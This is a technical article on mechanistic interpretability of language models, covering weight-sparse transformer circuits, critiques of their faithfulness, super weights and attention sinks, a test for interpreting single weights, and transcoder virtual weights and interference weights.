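An example with invented numbers shows why this is reliable. Suppose the query and key give the opening mark a score of 8 and four other tokens a score of 0 each. The softmax then places 99.9 per cent of the head's attention on the opening mark, since e⁸ is about 2,981 and e⁰ is 1. If the classifier's value is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head outputs very nearly 1 or −1, whatever the string contains.

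Here we can answer all three questions that "what does this parameter do?" combines. The weights into the classifier matter when a string opens, they compute the type of quotation mark, and their role is to supply the value that the attention head later copies. The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have 41 edges in total, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that someone might have found the circuit without knowing the task. They also found that, on ordinary training text, the channel the head writes to was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. They chose this example because it was so clean, and not all nodes are as clean as this one.

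### Counting brackets

A list in Python can contain other lists. At the end of a row, the model must output one closing bracket if the list is flat and two if it is nested. One attention head in the circuit for this task attends roughly equally to all tokens, so it averages the output of an "open bracket detector", which is active on each opening bracket. This average indicates the nesting depth. A later head applies a threshold to it, attending to the list only when the average is high enough and otherwise to a fixed "sink" that contributes nothing.

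Averaging is a poor way to count brackets because the result also depends on the number of tokens. If the detector gives 1 for each opening bracket and 0 for everything else, a nested list with two opening brackets among 10 tokens scores 0.2, and a flat list with one among 10 scores 0.1. But a nested list with two among 20 also scores 0.1. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the model would misclassify long nested lists as flat, and it did. They also got it to misclassify flat lists as nested by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list.

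This is better evidence than a low loss after pruning, because the mistake on long lists occurred in the complete model. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. That suggests they may count in a similar way, although other methods of counting could also fail on long lists.

Gao and colleagues' account of the circuit is incomplete. To simplify the circuit, they removed some components they judged redundant and rescaled others to compensate. The six channels they describe have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and another 59 attention channels and neurons, which they leave out of the description, have 1,217. They think the circuit would be hard to trace without knowing the task in advance.

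### Are the circuits faithful?

A pruned circuit may perform a task in a way that the full model doesn't. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) tested for this in two-layer models that Drori trained on the SimpleStories dataset.

| Channels in the residual stream | Proportion of weights that are nonzero | Nonzero weights |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | all (dense) | 1.4 million |
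| 1,024 | 1 in 64 | 0.5 million |
| 3,072 | 1 in 200 | 1.3 million |
| 4,096 | 1 in 500 | 0.9 million |

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim later used a sparse and a dense model from this work to test weights one at a time. Drori himself looked at three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" in a sentence with two names, and deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark. The main result of Gao and colleagues mostly held up. All three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on the two pronoun tasks, and two of them did on the question task. The circuits also looked interpretable, but he found four signs that the models did not use them.

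- *Pruning could solve a nonsense task.* Drori changed the right answers so that a sentence about a boy should continue with "is" and one about a girl with "when". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 per cent of the time, although no model had any reason to learn this. The sensible version needed about 10 nodes.
- *Attention patterns disappeared.* In the full model, a head attended from the last token to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to every token, and the circuit worked only because the remaining value channels were almost silent on everything but names.
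- *Nodes changed their meaning.* One node distinguished questions from statements after pruning but not before.
- *Circuits generalised differently from the model.* In the training examples for the two-name task, the names always belonged to people of opposite genders. A circuit could therefore succeed by using the gender of the first name, which is correct, or by choosing the opposite of the second. When both people had the same gender, the model with 3,072 channels was right 81 per cent of the time. Drori pruned it 100 times from different random starts, and many of the 77 circuits that reached the target loss gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on such sentences.

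Normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its overall size, is one way pruning can produce misleadingly small circuits. Suppose that ten nodes each add 1 in the direction of the correct answer, and the stream has size 20. After division, the signal is 10/20, or 0.5. If pruning keeps only two of the nodes and the size of the stream falls to 4, the signal is still 0.5 (2/4), so the two nodes appear to contribute as much as all ten did. When Drori held the divisor at its original value, the circuits became much larger, and they generalised better in one model but worse in another.

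Ablation can also hide nodes that cancel out. If one node raises a logit by 5 and another lowers it by 5, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, and an analyst could conclude that neither matters. A commenter on Drori's post who works on parameter decomposition reported similar problems in that field, and proposed having an adversary choose which of the supposedly irrelevant nodes to ablate to make the loss as high as possible. In the example, the adversary would remove only one of the two nodes and expose the mistake.

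Drori's results do not transfer directly to the OpenAI circuits, because he set the activations of removed nodes to zero rather than to their mean (mean ablation). He chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that mean ablation would have been more faithful and would have produced circuits with about 100 nodes, even for a task as simple as matching a pronoun. Another commenter, however, had generally found that mean ablation gave smaller circuits.

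Still, the criticism weakens one defence of mean ablation. Gao and colleagues accept that their circuits do not pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test in which an irrelevant node's activation should be replaceable with any value the node takes on ordinary text. They argue that freezing nodes at unnatural values should harm performance far more often than it helps, and so is unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is. But pruning searches through many combinations of nodes and keeps those that perform well, so it may find the rare combinations in which freezing helps by accident. Removing the circuit from the full model shows that its nodes matter there, but not that they play the same role as in the pruned model. The prediction about long lists is more secure because it concerned the behaviour of the unpruned model. Drori directs his criticism at the pruning algorithm and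 says that his results are little evidence about whether weight-sparse training is promising.

Comparisons between circuits also depend on the method used. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained dense and weight-sparse models to predict steps in simple logical proofs. The circuits in a dense model and in one with 75 per cent of its weights at zero seemed to share many attention heads when a fixed rule broke ties in the heads' scores. The overlap fell sharply when ties were broken at random.

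### Cost and scale

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an equally capable dense one, both to train and to run. This is partly because graphics processors get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. On Nvidia's H100, the units that multiply blocks can perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for all the others. Training also takes extra computation because the program has to calculate updates for every weight, including the zeros, before it can select which ones to keep. Better software would help, but Gao and colleagues do not expect models of this type ever to match the efficiency of dense ones.

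Gao and colleagues also found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and Barez and colleagues still describe this as a challenge in their 2026 review. The largest models of Sheng and Fu have about 416 million parameters, of which 90 per cent are zero and about 42 million are not. That is within the same range, and these models perform a much narrower task than writing code. In a comment on leogao's forum post *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), which announced the OpenAI work, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method could reach larger circuits, such as those for the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions. These presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour to be so large that people will need automated help to understand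 them.

### From sparse models to dense ones

Nobody is likely to train a leading model this way, so the method would be more useful if it could explain existing dense models. Gao and colleagues therefore train a sparse model alongside a dense one and connect the two with bridges. Each bridge sits before an attention block or an MLP and has an encoder, which converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which does the reverse. Training rewards accurate conversion. It also rewards hybrids, which join the earlier layers of one model to the later layers of the other through a bridge, for making the same predictions as the dense model. If this works, each layer of the sparse model serves the same function as the corresponding dense layer.

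To test the bridges, Gao and colleagues found a channel in the sparse model that represented the type of quotation mark. They gave both models a string that began with a double quotation mark, changed the channel to the value it would have for a single one, and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. In a second example, they altered a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon, and the dense model's prediction moved in the expected direction, but less steeply. They hand-picked both examples and call them preliminary. The examples show that the bridge can locate information in the dense model's activations, but not that the dense weights compute it in the same way as the sparse weights.

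Another approach is to rewrite the dense weights. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate each weight matrix W by a product AB of two sparse matrices. This inserts a layer of intermediate units, each of which reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of the smallest GPT-2 model. The combined errors gave a loss of 3.90 nats, but adjusting the remaining nonzero entries brought it down to 3.44. A model that they trained to be sparse from the start, with the same number of nonzero weights, reached 3.45 after training on about 140 times as much text.

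In circuit tests on four tasks, the converted model did about as well as the sparse-trained one on two and better on the others. However, both had about 27 million nonzero weights, which is 32 per cent of the number GPT-2 has in the same matrices and far more than 1 in 1,000. The comparison therefore doesn't show that conversion can produce circuits as simple as the one for closing strings. The final adjustment also trained the converted model to predict text rather than to imitate GPT-2, so it may no longer compute everything as GPT-2 did. Yan and colleagues have applied the factorisation to only one matrix of a model with 27 billion parameters, Qwen3.5-27B.

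In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) made attention sparse throughout a model with 7 billion parameters but left its weights dense. They trained the heads further to draw on as few tokens as possible while keeping the loss close to its original value. The loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29 nats, and the model used only 0.44 per cent of the possible links between tokens. Across their experiments, circuits for particular tasks had up to 100 times fewer connections between heads and MLPs. This makes it easier to see which parts of a model exchange information, but each part still contains dense matrices that nobody has interpreted.

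## Explaining one weight at a time

Researchers explained each circuit in weight-sparse models as a group of weights for one task. It is harder to tell whether a single weight has its own meaning across all of a model's inputs. Removing one weight from a language model usually barely changes its predictions. A few weights have a very large effect, but the size of that effect doesn't show what the weight does.

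### Super weights

The extreme case is the super weight, a single number whose removal wrecks a language model. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes one in Llama-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters. Given the words "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicts "cold" with 81.4 per cent probability. With the super weight set to zero, its top prediction is "the", at 9 per cent.

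| Version of Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven benchmarks | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| Without the super weight | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Without the 7,000 other largest weights | 69.2% | 6.08 |

Perplexity is e raised to the cross-entropy loss, so removing the super weight raises the loss from 1.74 to 7.10 nats. Removing the 7,000 other weights together does little harm, even though some of them are larger than the super weight.

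Yu and colleagues find super weights by running a single prompt and looking for a layer where both the input and the output of one matrix contain an extremely large value. Most of the models they examined have no more than three super weights, and the most they found in any model was six.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models by zeroing the weights that Yu and colleagues had listed. In OLMo-1B, perplexity rose 3,663-fold. Zeroing weights chosen by size in five other models had no measurable effect. They conclude that the phenomenon is not universal. But the super weight in Llama-7B is not that model's largest weight, so choosing by size may have missed the super weights in the other five models.

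### What a super weight does

Later work explains much of the function of the super weight in Llama-2-7B, a successor to Llama-7B. This weight is in the MLP of the second layer and connects neuron 7,890 to coordinate 2,533 of the residual stream. A neuron in this type of MLP has two incoming weight vectors, w and v, and its activation is SiLU(w·x)·(v·x), where SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. The mechanism has four steps:

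1. The first token in a text can attend only to itself, so attention does not average its value vector with any others. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, show that this sets it apart from later tokens, and that neuron 7,890 responds strongly to it and hardly at all to the rest.
2. The neuron amplifies the difference. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that in this layer SiLU leaves its input almost unchanged for such tokens, and that w and v point in nearly the same direction. The activation is therefore roughly a square, as in a bilinear layer, and an input twice as strong in that direction produces four times the activation.
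3. The super weight multiplies this activation and adds the result to coordinate 2,533. The value there is now orders of magnitude larger than normal, and it stays in the residual stream until a layer near the end cancels it. Researchers call it a massive activation.
4. The normalisation before each attention block leaves almost nothing of the first token's vector except the few enormous coordinates, so the token looks almost the same to later attention heads whatever word it is. Many heads then attend to it by default, which makes it an "attention sink".

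Li and colleagues tested the first step by preventing a token in the middle of a text from attending to anything before it. That token became an attention sink too. Which word comes first matters little. In the seven models that Sun and colleagues tested, at least 98 per cent of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first.

A head may need a sink because its attention has to add up to 1 even when the head has no useful information to move. Attending to a nearly constant token adds a nearly constant vector to the head's output, much as a bias would. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes an experiment that supports this explanation. When researchers trained a GPT-2 model with explicit biases in its attention heads, both the massive activations and the sinks disappeared.

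This account doesn't cover everything the weight does. When Yu and colleagues removed the super weight from Llama-7B but restored the massive activation by hand, they regained only about 42 per cent of the lost accuracy, and perplexity was still 721. They also found that removing the weight makes common words and punctuation more likely, which the four steps do not explain. The probability of a comma, for example, rises about tenfold. Not all models work this way, either. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink in that model to different parts, including a learned query bias.

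Roughly, then, the super weight matters on practically any text, and it amplifies a signal from the first token, which helps to create a constant that later heads use. However, most of this explanation is about the neuron before the weight, the normalisation after it and heads in later layers. Massive activations also begin in a single layer in Qwen3-4B, but Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, attribute them to the normalisation and MLP weights acting together.

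The weight's importance also seems to come more from the network's design than from anything the weight stores about language. Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an extra normalisation step after each block. The model's largest activation was 520, compared with 3,818 in the standard design, and its perplexity was slightly better, at 9.8 instead of 10.1.

Importance is also a poor guide to which weights are worth training. Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 100 to 8,192 largest weights of OLMo-1B on multiple-choice science questions, and accuracy fell from 61 per cent to about 25 per cent, which is no better than guessing. Training 4,096 weights chosen at random from the same type of matrix raised accuracy from 61 to 64 per cent.

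### A test for single weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim start from the opposite end. They take any nonzero weight, however unimportant, and test whether a short rule can describe the places in a text where it matters. A program carries out the whole procedure:

1. Set the weight to zero and run the original and altered models on the same text. Measure the KL divergence between their predictions at every position.
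2. Collect the positions with the largest divergences, until together they account for 90 per cent of the total. Keep eight tokens of context on either side of each.
3. Give these passages to a language model, normally Gemini 3 Flash, and ask for a short Python function that returns "true" at positions of this kind and "false" elsewhere. Repeat until there are 100 candidate rules.
4. For each rule, run the altered model again, but restore the weight wherever the rule is true. Then do the reverse, restoring it only where the rule is false.
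5. Keep the rule with the best score.

The score depends on four losses. Let L be the loss of the original model and L₀ the loss with the weight removed everywhere. L₁ is the loss with the weight restored only where the rule is true, and L₂ the loss with it restored only where the rule is false. Then

recovery = 1 − (L₁ − L)/(L₀ − L)

inverse = 1 − (L₂ − L)/(L₀ − L)

score = the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse)

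Recovery is the share of the weight's effect that returns when the weight acts only at positions where the rule is true, and inverse is the share that returns when it acts only at the other positions. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and is true at no more than half of all positions (the coverage cap).

In an invented example, the proposed rule for a weight is "the current token is a number", which is true at 6 per cent of positions. The original loss is 2.3000 nats, and removing the weight raises it to 2.3010. Restoring the weight only on numbers lowers the loss to 2.3001, so recovery is 1 − 0.0001/0.0010 = 0.9. Restoring it everywhere except on numbers gives 2.3008, so recovery for the inverse rule is 1 − 0.0008/0.0010 = 0.2. The score is 0.8, the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, and the rule passes.

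Low recovery can show that a rule is too narrow. If the rule were "the current token is 7", restoring the weight only on those tokens might lower the loss only to 2.3009, a recovery of 0.1.

The second score adds information because attention carries signals between positions. If each position were independent of the others, recovery and inverse would always add up to 1. Suppose a later head needs the weight's signal from only one number in a passage, and any number will do. A rule that covers only the even numbers could then have a recovery of 1, although the odd numbers would work just as well. The inverse would also be 1, so the score would be 0.

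Neither score penalizes a rule for being too broad. A rule that is always true gets a perfect recovery of 1 and inverse of 0 even though it describes nothing, so the test needs the coverage cap. The cap also limits rules that are true at random positions, which recover a share of the effect roughly equal to their coverage and so should score no more than about 0.5.

However, the score does not penalise breadth in rules that apply to less than half of all positions, which is a generous limit. In the example, "the current token is a number or a punctuation mark" would score as well as the correct rule, because restoring the weight where it has no effect changes nothing. Some rules that pass may therefore be broader than necessary.

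Finally, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim test the chosen rule on fresh text, because the best of 100 rules may fit the original passages by luck. They divide their text into 12 slices and use the first to write and select the rules. They then score the chosen rule once on a second slice, and then on the other ten. They call a weight "robustly" interpretable if its average score over those ten reaches 0.75 and is clearly above the score expected for an uninterpretable weight, given how much the score varies between slices.

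### How many weights pass

The researchers applied the test to samples of nonzero MLP weights from four models. Two of the models are weight-sparse. About 99 per cent of the weights are zero in the code model of Gao and colleagues, and about 98 per cent are zero in one of Drori's story models. The other two are Drori's dense model and Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model with 70 million parameters.

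| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed on one new slice | Robust over ten new slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

According to the paper's abstract, 12 to 31 per cent of a sparse model's weights have a short description. That range matches none of these columns, and the paper doesn't include a definition that would produce it. The closest figure, in the introduction, is up to 20 to 30 per cent of the sparse models' weights that have a large effect on the loss. For nonzero MLP weights in general, the robust rates of 15.0 and 9.6 per cent are the safest to quote.

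Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also state that the great majority of parameters in these sparse models have an explanation, because a weight of zero contributes nothing. This is true but not very informative. If 99 per cent of a model's weights are zero and 15 per cent of the others pass, 99.15 per cent have an explanation, and the zeros account for 99 of those percentage points.

The difference between sparse and dense models is more impressive than the rates themselves. Drori's two models share the same general design and training text, but the robust rate is about six times higher in the sparse one. The researchers also estimated how much of the variation in scores between weights comes from the weights themselves and how much from the sample of text used. The weights accounted for 85 to 90 per cent of the variation in the sparse models, compared with only 47 per cent in Pythia-70m.

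One weight in the sparse code model matters only where the current token is "import" or "from". This rule has a recovery of 100 per cent and an inverse of 0, so it fits almost perfectly. Removing the weight raises the loss by 0.00042 nats, while removing the super weight from Llama-7B raised that model's loss by more than 10,000 times as much.

The super weight would probably fail this test. If removing it damages predictions almost everywhere, a rule that is true at no more than half of the positions is unlikely to recover three-quarters of the loss. The test is designed for weights with specialised uses, so a weight can have a clear but general function and still fail.

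### Nine weights into one neuron

The sparse code model has a neuron that responds mainly to numbers. It has nine nonzero incoming weights, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim obtained a separate rule for each. Some weights matter for one-digit numbers, others for two- or three-digit numbers, and others for numbers in general. The neuron adds their contributions, so someone who looked only at its activations would probably label it "detects digits" and not see that it combines several narrower detectors.

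A neuron in Drori's sparse model shows more clearly what the weights can add. Its activation is high on verbs of speech such as "said" and "whispered". It has 86 nonzero incoming weights, and the researchers examined the 20 with the strongest effects:

- Six raise the activation on verbs of speech.
- Three lower it on words such as "thought" and "believed".
- One lowers it on "would" and "could".
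- Seven respond to commas and full stops at the edges of clauses.
- Three respond to particular words or phrases, such as "as".

A label based on the neuron's highest activations would miss the second group, which stops the neuron from confusing speech with thought. But not all of these descriptions pass the test. The rule for "would" and "could" has a recovery of only 0.27, but the researchers accept it because it fits the neighbouring weights. They are then interpreting the neuron as a whole rather than each weight by itself.

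Similarly, some of the meaning in the digit neuron may belong to the channels that its weights read from. A weight has no effect on the neuron when its channel is zero. If a channel is active only on three-digit numbers, every weight that reads from it will appear to be about three-digit numbers. This is consistent with Olah's view that a parameter takes its meaning from the variables it connects. The weight's own properties are its sign and size, which the rules do not include.

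### What the rules leave out

The rules describe only when a weight matters. The rule for "import" and "from", for example, doesn't specify which next tokens the weight makes more likely. The KL measurements contain some of this information because they compare whole sets of predictions, but the test scores rules only on where the weight matters.

The rules also use little context. Most check whether a single token is in a list, and even the longer ones rarely depend on more than two or three neighbouring tokens. None of them tracks a state such as "inside an open string", although the string-closing circuit in the same model depends on that state. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined one weight in that circuit, which makes the model less likely to close a string too early. The best rule limited to the current token scored −0.98, while the best rule that could also use up to eight previous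 tokens scored 0.83. A weight can thus go from failing badly to passing without any change in the model. These Python functions still can't express rules about meaning, such as whether a phrase refers to a person.

The results also depend on which language model writes the rules. When the researchers repeated the work with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-4o, stronger models found more rules, and the share of weights that passed differed by up to about 30 percentage points. That is about as large as the widest gap between a sparse and a dense model in the table. The four models being explained kept the same order whichever language model wrote the rules, so the comparison between them is more trustworthy than any single rate. The researchers regard their rates as a lower bound on what the method could find. A better rule-writer would probably raise the rates, though a stricter limit on breadth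 might lower them.

Weights with tiny effects are a more basic problem, because the test divides by the effect. If removing a weight changes the loss by 0.000001 nats and rounding errors are about the same size, the errors alone can move the recovery from 0 to 1. A small total effect can also result from gains and losses that cancel out. In all four models, some weights have effects below 0.000001 nats, and a high score for these weights means very little.

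In the two sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with effects of at least 0.0001 nats are robustly interpretable. Drori's dense model has few weights with effects that large, and the sample from Pythia-70m contained none. Dense models may therefore have low rates partly because their weights are too weak to judge one at a time. But this doesn't explain the whole difference, because Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found the same order among the models when they compared weights with effects of similar size. They expect the raw weights of dense models to be the wrong units for this test, and hope to apply it to learned components once researchers find a suitable set.

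## Connections between learned features, and interference weights

The raw weights of a dense model may be the wrong units to interpret, so researchers can first train a second, simpler network to re-express the model's activations as features that people can name. They then calculate from the weights how strongly each feature affects the others. In Olah's comparison of a network to a program, finding the features corresponds to identifying the variables before reading the code. The calculation is easy, but many of the connections it produces serve no purpose and are hard to distinguish from the useful ones.

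### From features to virtual weights

A sparse autoencoder finds features at one point in a network. Between two such points there is usually an MLP. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) points out that an autoencoder's features are typically combinations of a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, so no single number describes how a feature before the MLP affects a feature after it. A transcoder avoids this by imitating the whole MLP. It is a wider layer that takes the MLP's input x and predicts its output y:

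a = JumpReLU(W_enc x)

y ≈ W_dec a

The entries of a are the feature activations. Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of W_enc), which determines what it responds to, and a decoder vector (a column of W_dec), which it writes to the residual stream. JumpReLU leaves values above a threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Training reduces prediction error and penalises active features, so only a few are active on any token.

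The direct effect of an earlier feature on a later one is then the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder vector and the later one's encoder vector, which researchers call a virtual weight. If the decoder vector is (2, 1, 0) and the encoder vector is (1, −1, 3), the virtual weight is 2 − 1 + 0 = 1, so each unit of activation in the earlier feature adds 1 to the later feature's input. Apart from rescaling by normalisation, this number is the same for every text. Rotating the residual stream doesn't change it either, because both vectors rotate together. The token tables of Elhage and colleagues also contain virtual weights, but these connect tokens instead of features.

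It is less clear how much the new features improve on neurons. The subtitle of *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) calls many transcoder features "neurons in disguise". But the paper also reports weak evidence of a real improvement in one case, where features that respond most strongly to the word "red" combine a few polysemantic neurons.

### How interference arises

Even perfect features would not make every virtual weight meaningful. Suppose a network has to pass three features through a residual stream with two dimensions, and gives them the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. An earlier layer writes each feature along its direction, and a later layer reads each feature along the same direction. The virtual weights are the dot products:

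| | From feature 1 | From feature 2 | From feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To feature 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| To feature 2 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| To feature 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The network needed only the diagonal weights. The six weights of −0.5 exist only because the feature directions overlap, but a reader who took them at face value would infer that each feature suppresses the other two.

Whether these weights matter depends on the input. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the later layer receives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU turns the negative numbers into zero, so the output is exactly right. If features 1 and 2 are both active, the later layer receives 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features arrive at half strength. But if these two features never occur together in the training text, the weights between them cause no errors there, and there is no training pressure to shrink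 them.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), Olah called the general effect weight superposition and worked out its size. An intended weight from feature i to feature j also creates an unintended weight from feature k to feature l, equal to the intended weight multiplied by the overlap between i and k and by the overlap between j and l. If both overlaps are 0.1, an intended weight of 1 creates an unintended weight of only 0.01. But a large model has many intended weights, and if 10,000 of them each contribute 0.01 with a random sign, the sum is typically about 1, as large as an intended weight. Olah also noted that these unintended contributions can sometimes be helpful.

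### Explaining one input at a time

One way to avoid the problem is to explain the model's behavior on one input at a time instead of on all inputs at once. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic built attribution graphs, each of which explains one output on one prompt. They studied Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller research model with 18 layers. Their largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features and was a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature can contribute to the outputs of several later MLPs as well as the one in its own layer.

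They construct a graph as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt and replace its MLPs with the transcoder. Add back whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, as fixed "error nodes" that nobody can interpret.
2. Freeze the attention proportions and the divisors used in normalisation at their values for this prompt. The input to each feature is now a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error nodes.
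3. Calculate each contribution by multiplying the activation of the source by its weight to the target, including any paths through the frozen attention heads.
4. Keep only the nodes and connections with the most influence on the output.

A feature that is inactive on the prompt contributes nothing, however large its virtual weights are. Of the millions of features, on the order of a hundred are active at each token. Even a short prompt can have millions of connections, but the last step typically keeps only about one in 500. Other researchers have since used the method on different kinds of model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to Gemma-3-4b-it, which takes images as well as text.

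For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Haiku shows separate paths that converge at the end. Some estimate the sum, and another computes its last digit from 6 and 9. When the researchers reversed the activations of the features for a final 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as though it were adding 9 to 9 in the ones place. The same intervention on the features for a final 9 gave 91, although adding 6 to 6 would have given 92.

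A graph built with frozen attention cannot show why a head attends where it does. For example, when an induction head continues a repeated name, the graph traces the prediction to the earlier occurrence but doesn't show why the head attended to it.

The transcoder may also compute its outputs by a different mechanism from the original model, in which case it lacks what Ameisen and colleagues call mechanistic faithfulness. They perturbed the activations of the 18-layer model and of its transcoder version in the same way and compared the effects. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew considerably over further layers.

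### Global weights in Anthropic's models

Ameisen and colleagues also tried to read the virtual weights directly. In the 18-layer model, they listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games. Many led to features with no clear relation to games. They then examined the connections of 1,000 features over about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest one-in-a-million positive weights, a significant proportion connected features that were never active at the same time. They say this suggests interference but doesn't prove it, because those features might be active together in a larger sample of text.

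To filter the weights, they multiplied each one by a measure of how often its two features are active together. If V is the virtual weight, aᵢ the activation of the source and aⱼ that of the target, the adjusted weight is

V · average(aᵢ aⱼ) / average(aⱼ)

The factor after V is the source's average activation, weighted at each position by the target's activation. Ameisen and colleagues call the result target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA. A virtual weight of 5 between features that are never active together becomes 0. A virtual weight of 0.2 becomes 0.8 if the weighted average is 4.

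Many more of the game feature's connections made sense when ranked by TWERA. But the example of 0.2 also shows a weakness, because a connection with a tiny virtual weight can reach the top of the ranking through activation statistics alone. *Circuit Insights* (2025) objects that the method depends on the dataset, which limits its reliability as an account of the weights. TWERA also handles suppression badly. If one feature always switches another off, the two are never active together, so the connection that causes the suppression gets a score of zero.

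Restricting the subject matter to addition worked better. The researchers gave Haiku all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and considered only features active on at least ten of them. Most of the virtual weights between these features were interpretable without adjustment. Features for sums ending in 5, for example, received input from features for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8. Unlike an attribution graph, which covers a single addition, this description covers every addition in the set.

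Outside such narrow domains, Ameisen and colleagues found global connections difficult to understand, partly because of interference and partly because the basic virtual weights leave out the effects that features have on each other through attention heads.

### Toy models with a known answer

Nobody knows which connections in Haiku are the intended ones. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, therefore used small networks where they did know. Their simplest one computes

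x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where W compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and Wᵀ expands them again. This is the design of the 2022 toy models of superposition, but they read it as a set of connections: WᵀW contains the virtual weights, as in the example with three features, and the intended weights are those that connect each feature to itself.

They propose two main definitions of interference:

- *Difference from the ideal.* Interference is the observed weight minus the weight that the network would have if its features did not have to share dimensions.
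- *Effect on the loss.* A weight is an interference weight if removing it lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged.

Suppose the ideal weight between two features is 1 and the observed weight is 0.9. The first definition splits each weight into an ideal part and an interference part, so this weight contains −0.1 of interference. The second classifies each weight as either entirely real or entirely interference, and this one is real because removing it would make the network worse.

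The researchers also trained the network a second time from a different random start. The intended weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one did not predict those in the other. Anthropic had seen a similar pattern in 2023 when it compared features from two one-layer language models.

In this simple network, the intended weights are mostly larger than the rest, so a size cut-off would separate them fairly well. Separating them this way is harder in real models. Olah and colleagues reproduced the difficulty in a second network, which also passes 128 features through 16 dimensions but connects them to one another by a sparse random matrix instead of connecting each feature to itself. Many intended and unintended weights in this second network were of similar size.

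A third experiment helps explain how interference weights can become large. The network had two sets of 100 features, and features from different sets were never active together. The virtual weights between the sets varied more than those within a set, and some were very large and negative. The example with three features would lead us to expect this, since overlap between two features does no harm if they are never active together.

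Both definitions take a lot of computation to apply. A transcoder with 30 million features has 900 trillion possible pairs, and Olah and colleagues expect that large models will eventually need billions of features. They compared measures that take less computation, including a weight's size and TWERA, with the weight's actual effect on the loss. These measures looked much more promising when judged by how much of the total benefit they preserved than by how many of the useful weights they found. The researchers describe all of these results as preliminary and ask readers to place little confidence in them.

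### Every virtual weight in a one-layer transformer

The toy networks show that interference weights can exist. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for them in a language model in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They trained a model small enough that they could calculate every virtual weight. It has a single layer with four attention heads and 1,024 MLP neurons, a residual stream of 256 dimensions and 2.9 million parameters. It has no normalisation, so each path through it is a fixed product of matrices. They trained it on English text and computer code, and trained a transcoder with 4,096 features to replace the MLP.

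The virtual weights fall into six families. An input can be any of 4,096 tokens or 1,024 positions, and there are 4,096 logits.

| Connection | Virtual weights (millions) |
|---|---|
| Input to logit, directly | 21.0 |
| Input to logit, through an attention head | 83.9 |
| Input to feature, directly | 21.0 |
| Input to feature, through an attention head | 83.9 |
| Feature to logit | 16.8 |
| Input to input, setting where each head attends | 104.9 |

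Together, the connections between features come to about 331 million, more than 100 times the number of parameters, because each pair of features now has its own number instead of sharing the 256 dimensions. No one could therefore delete just one of these numbers in the original model.

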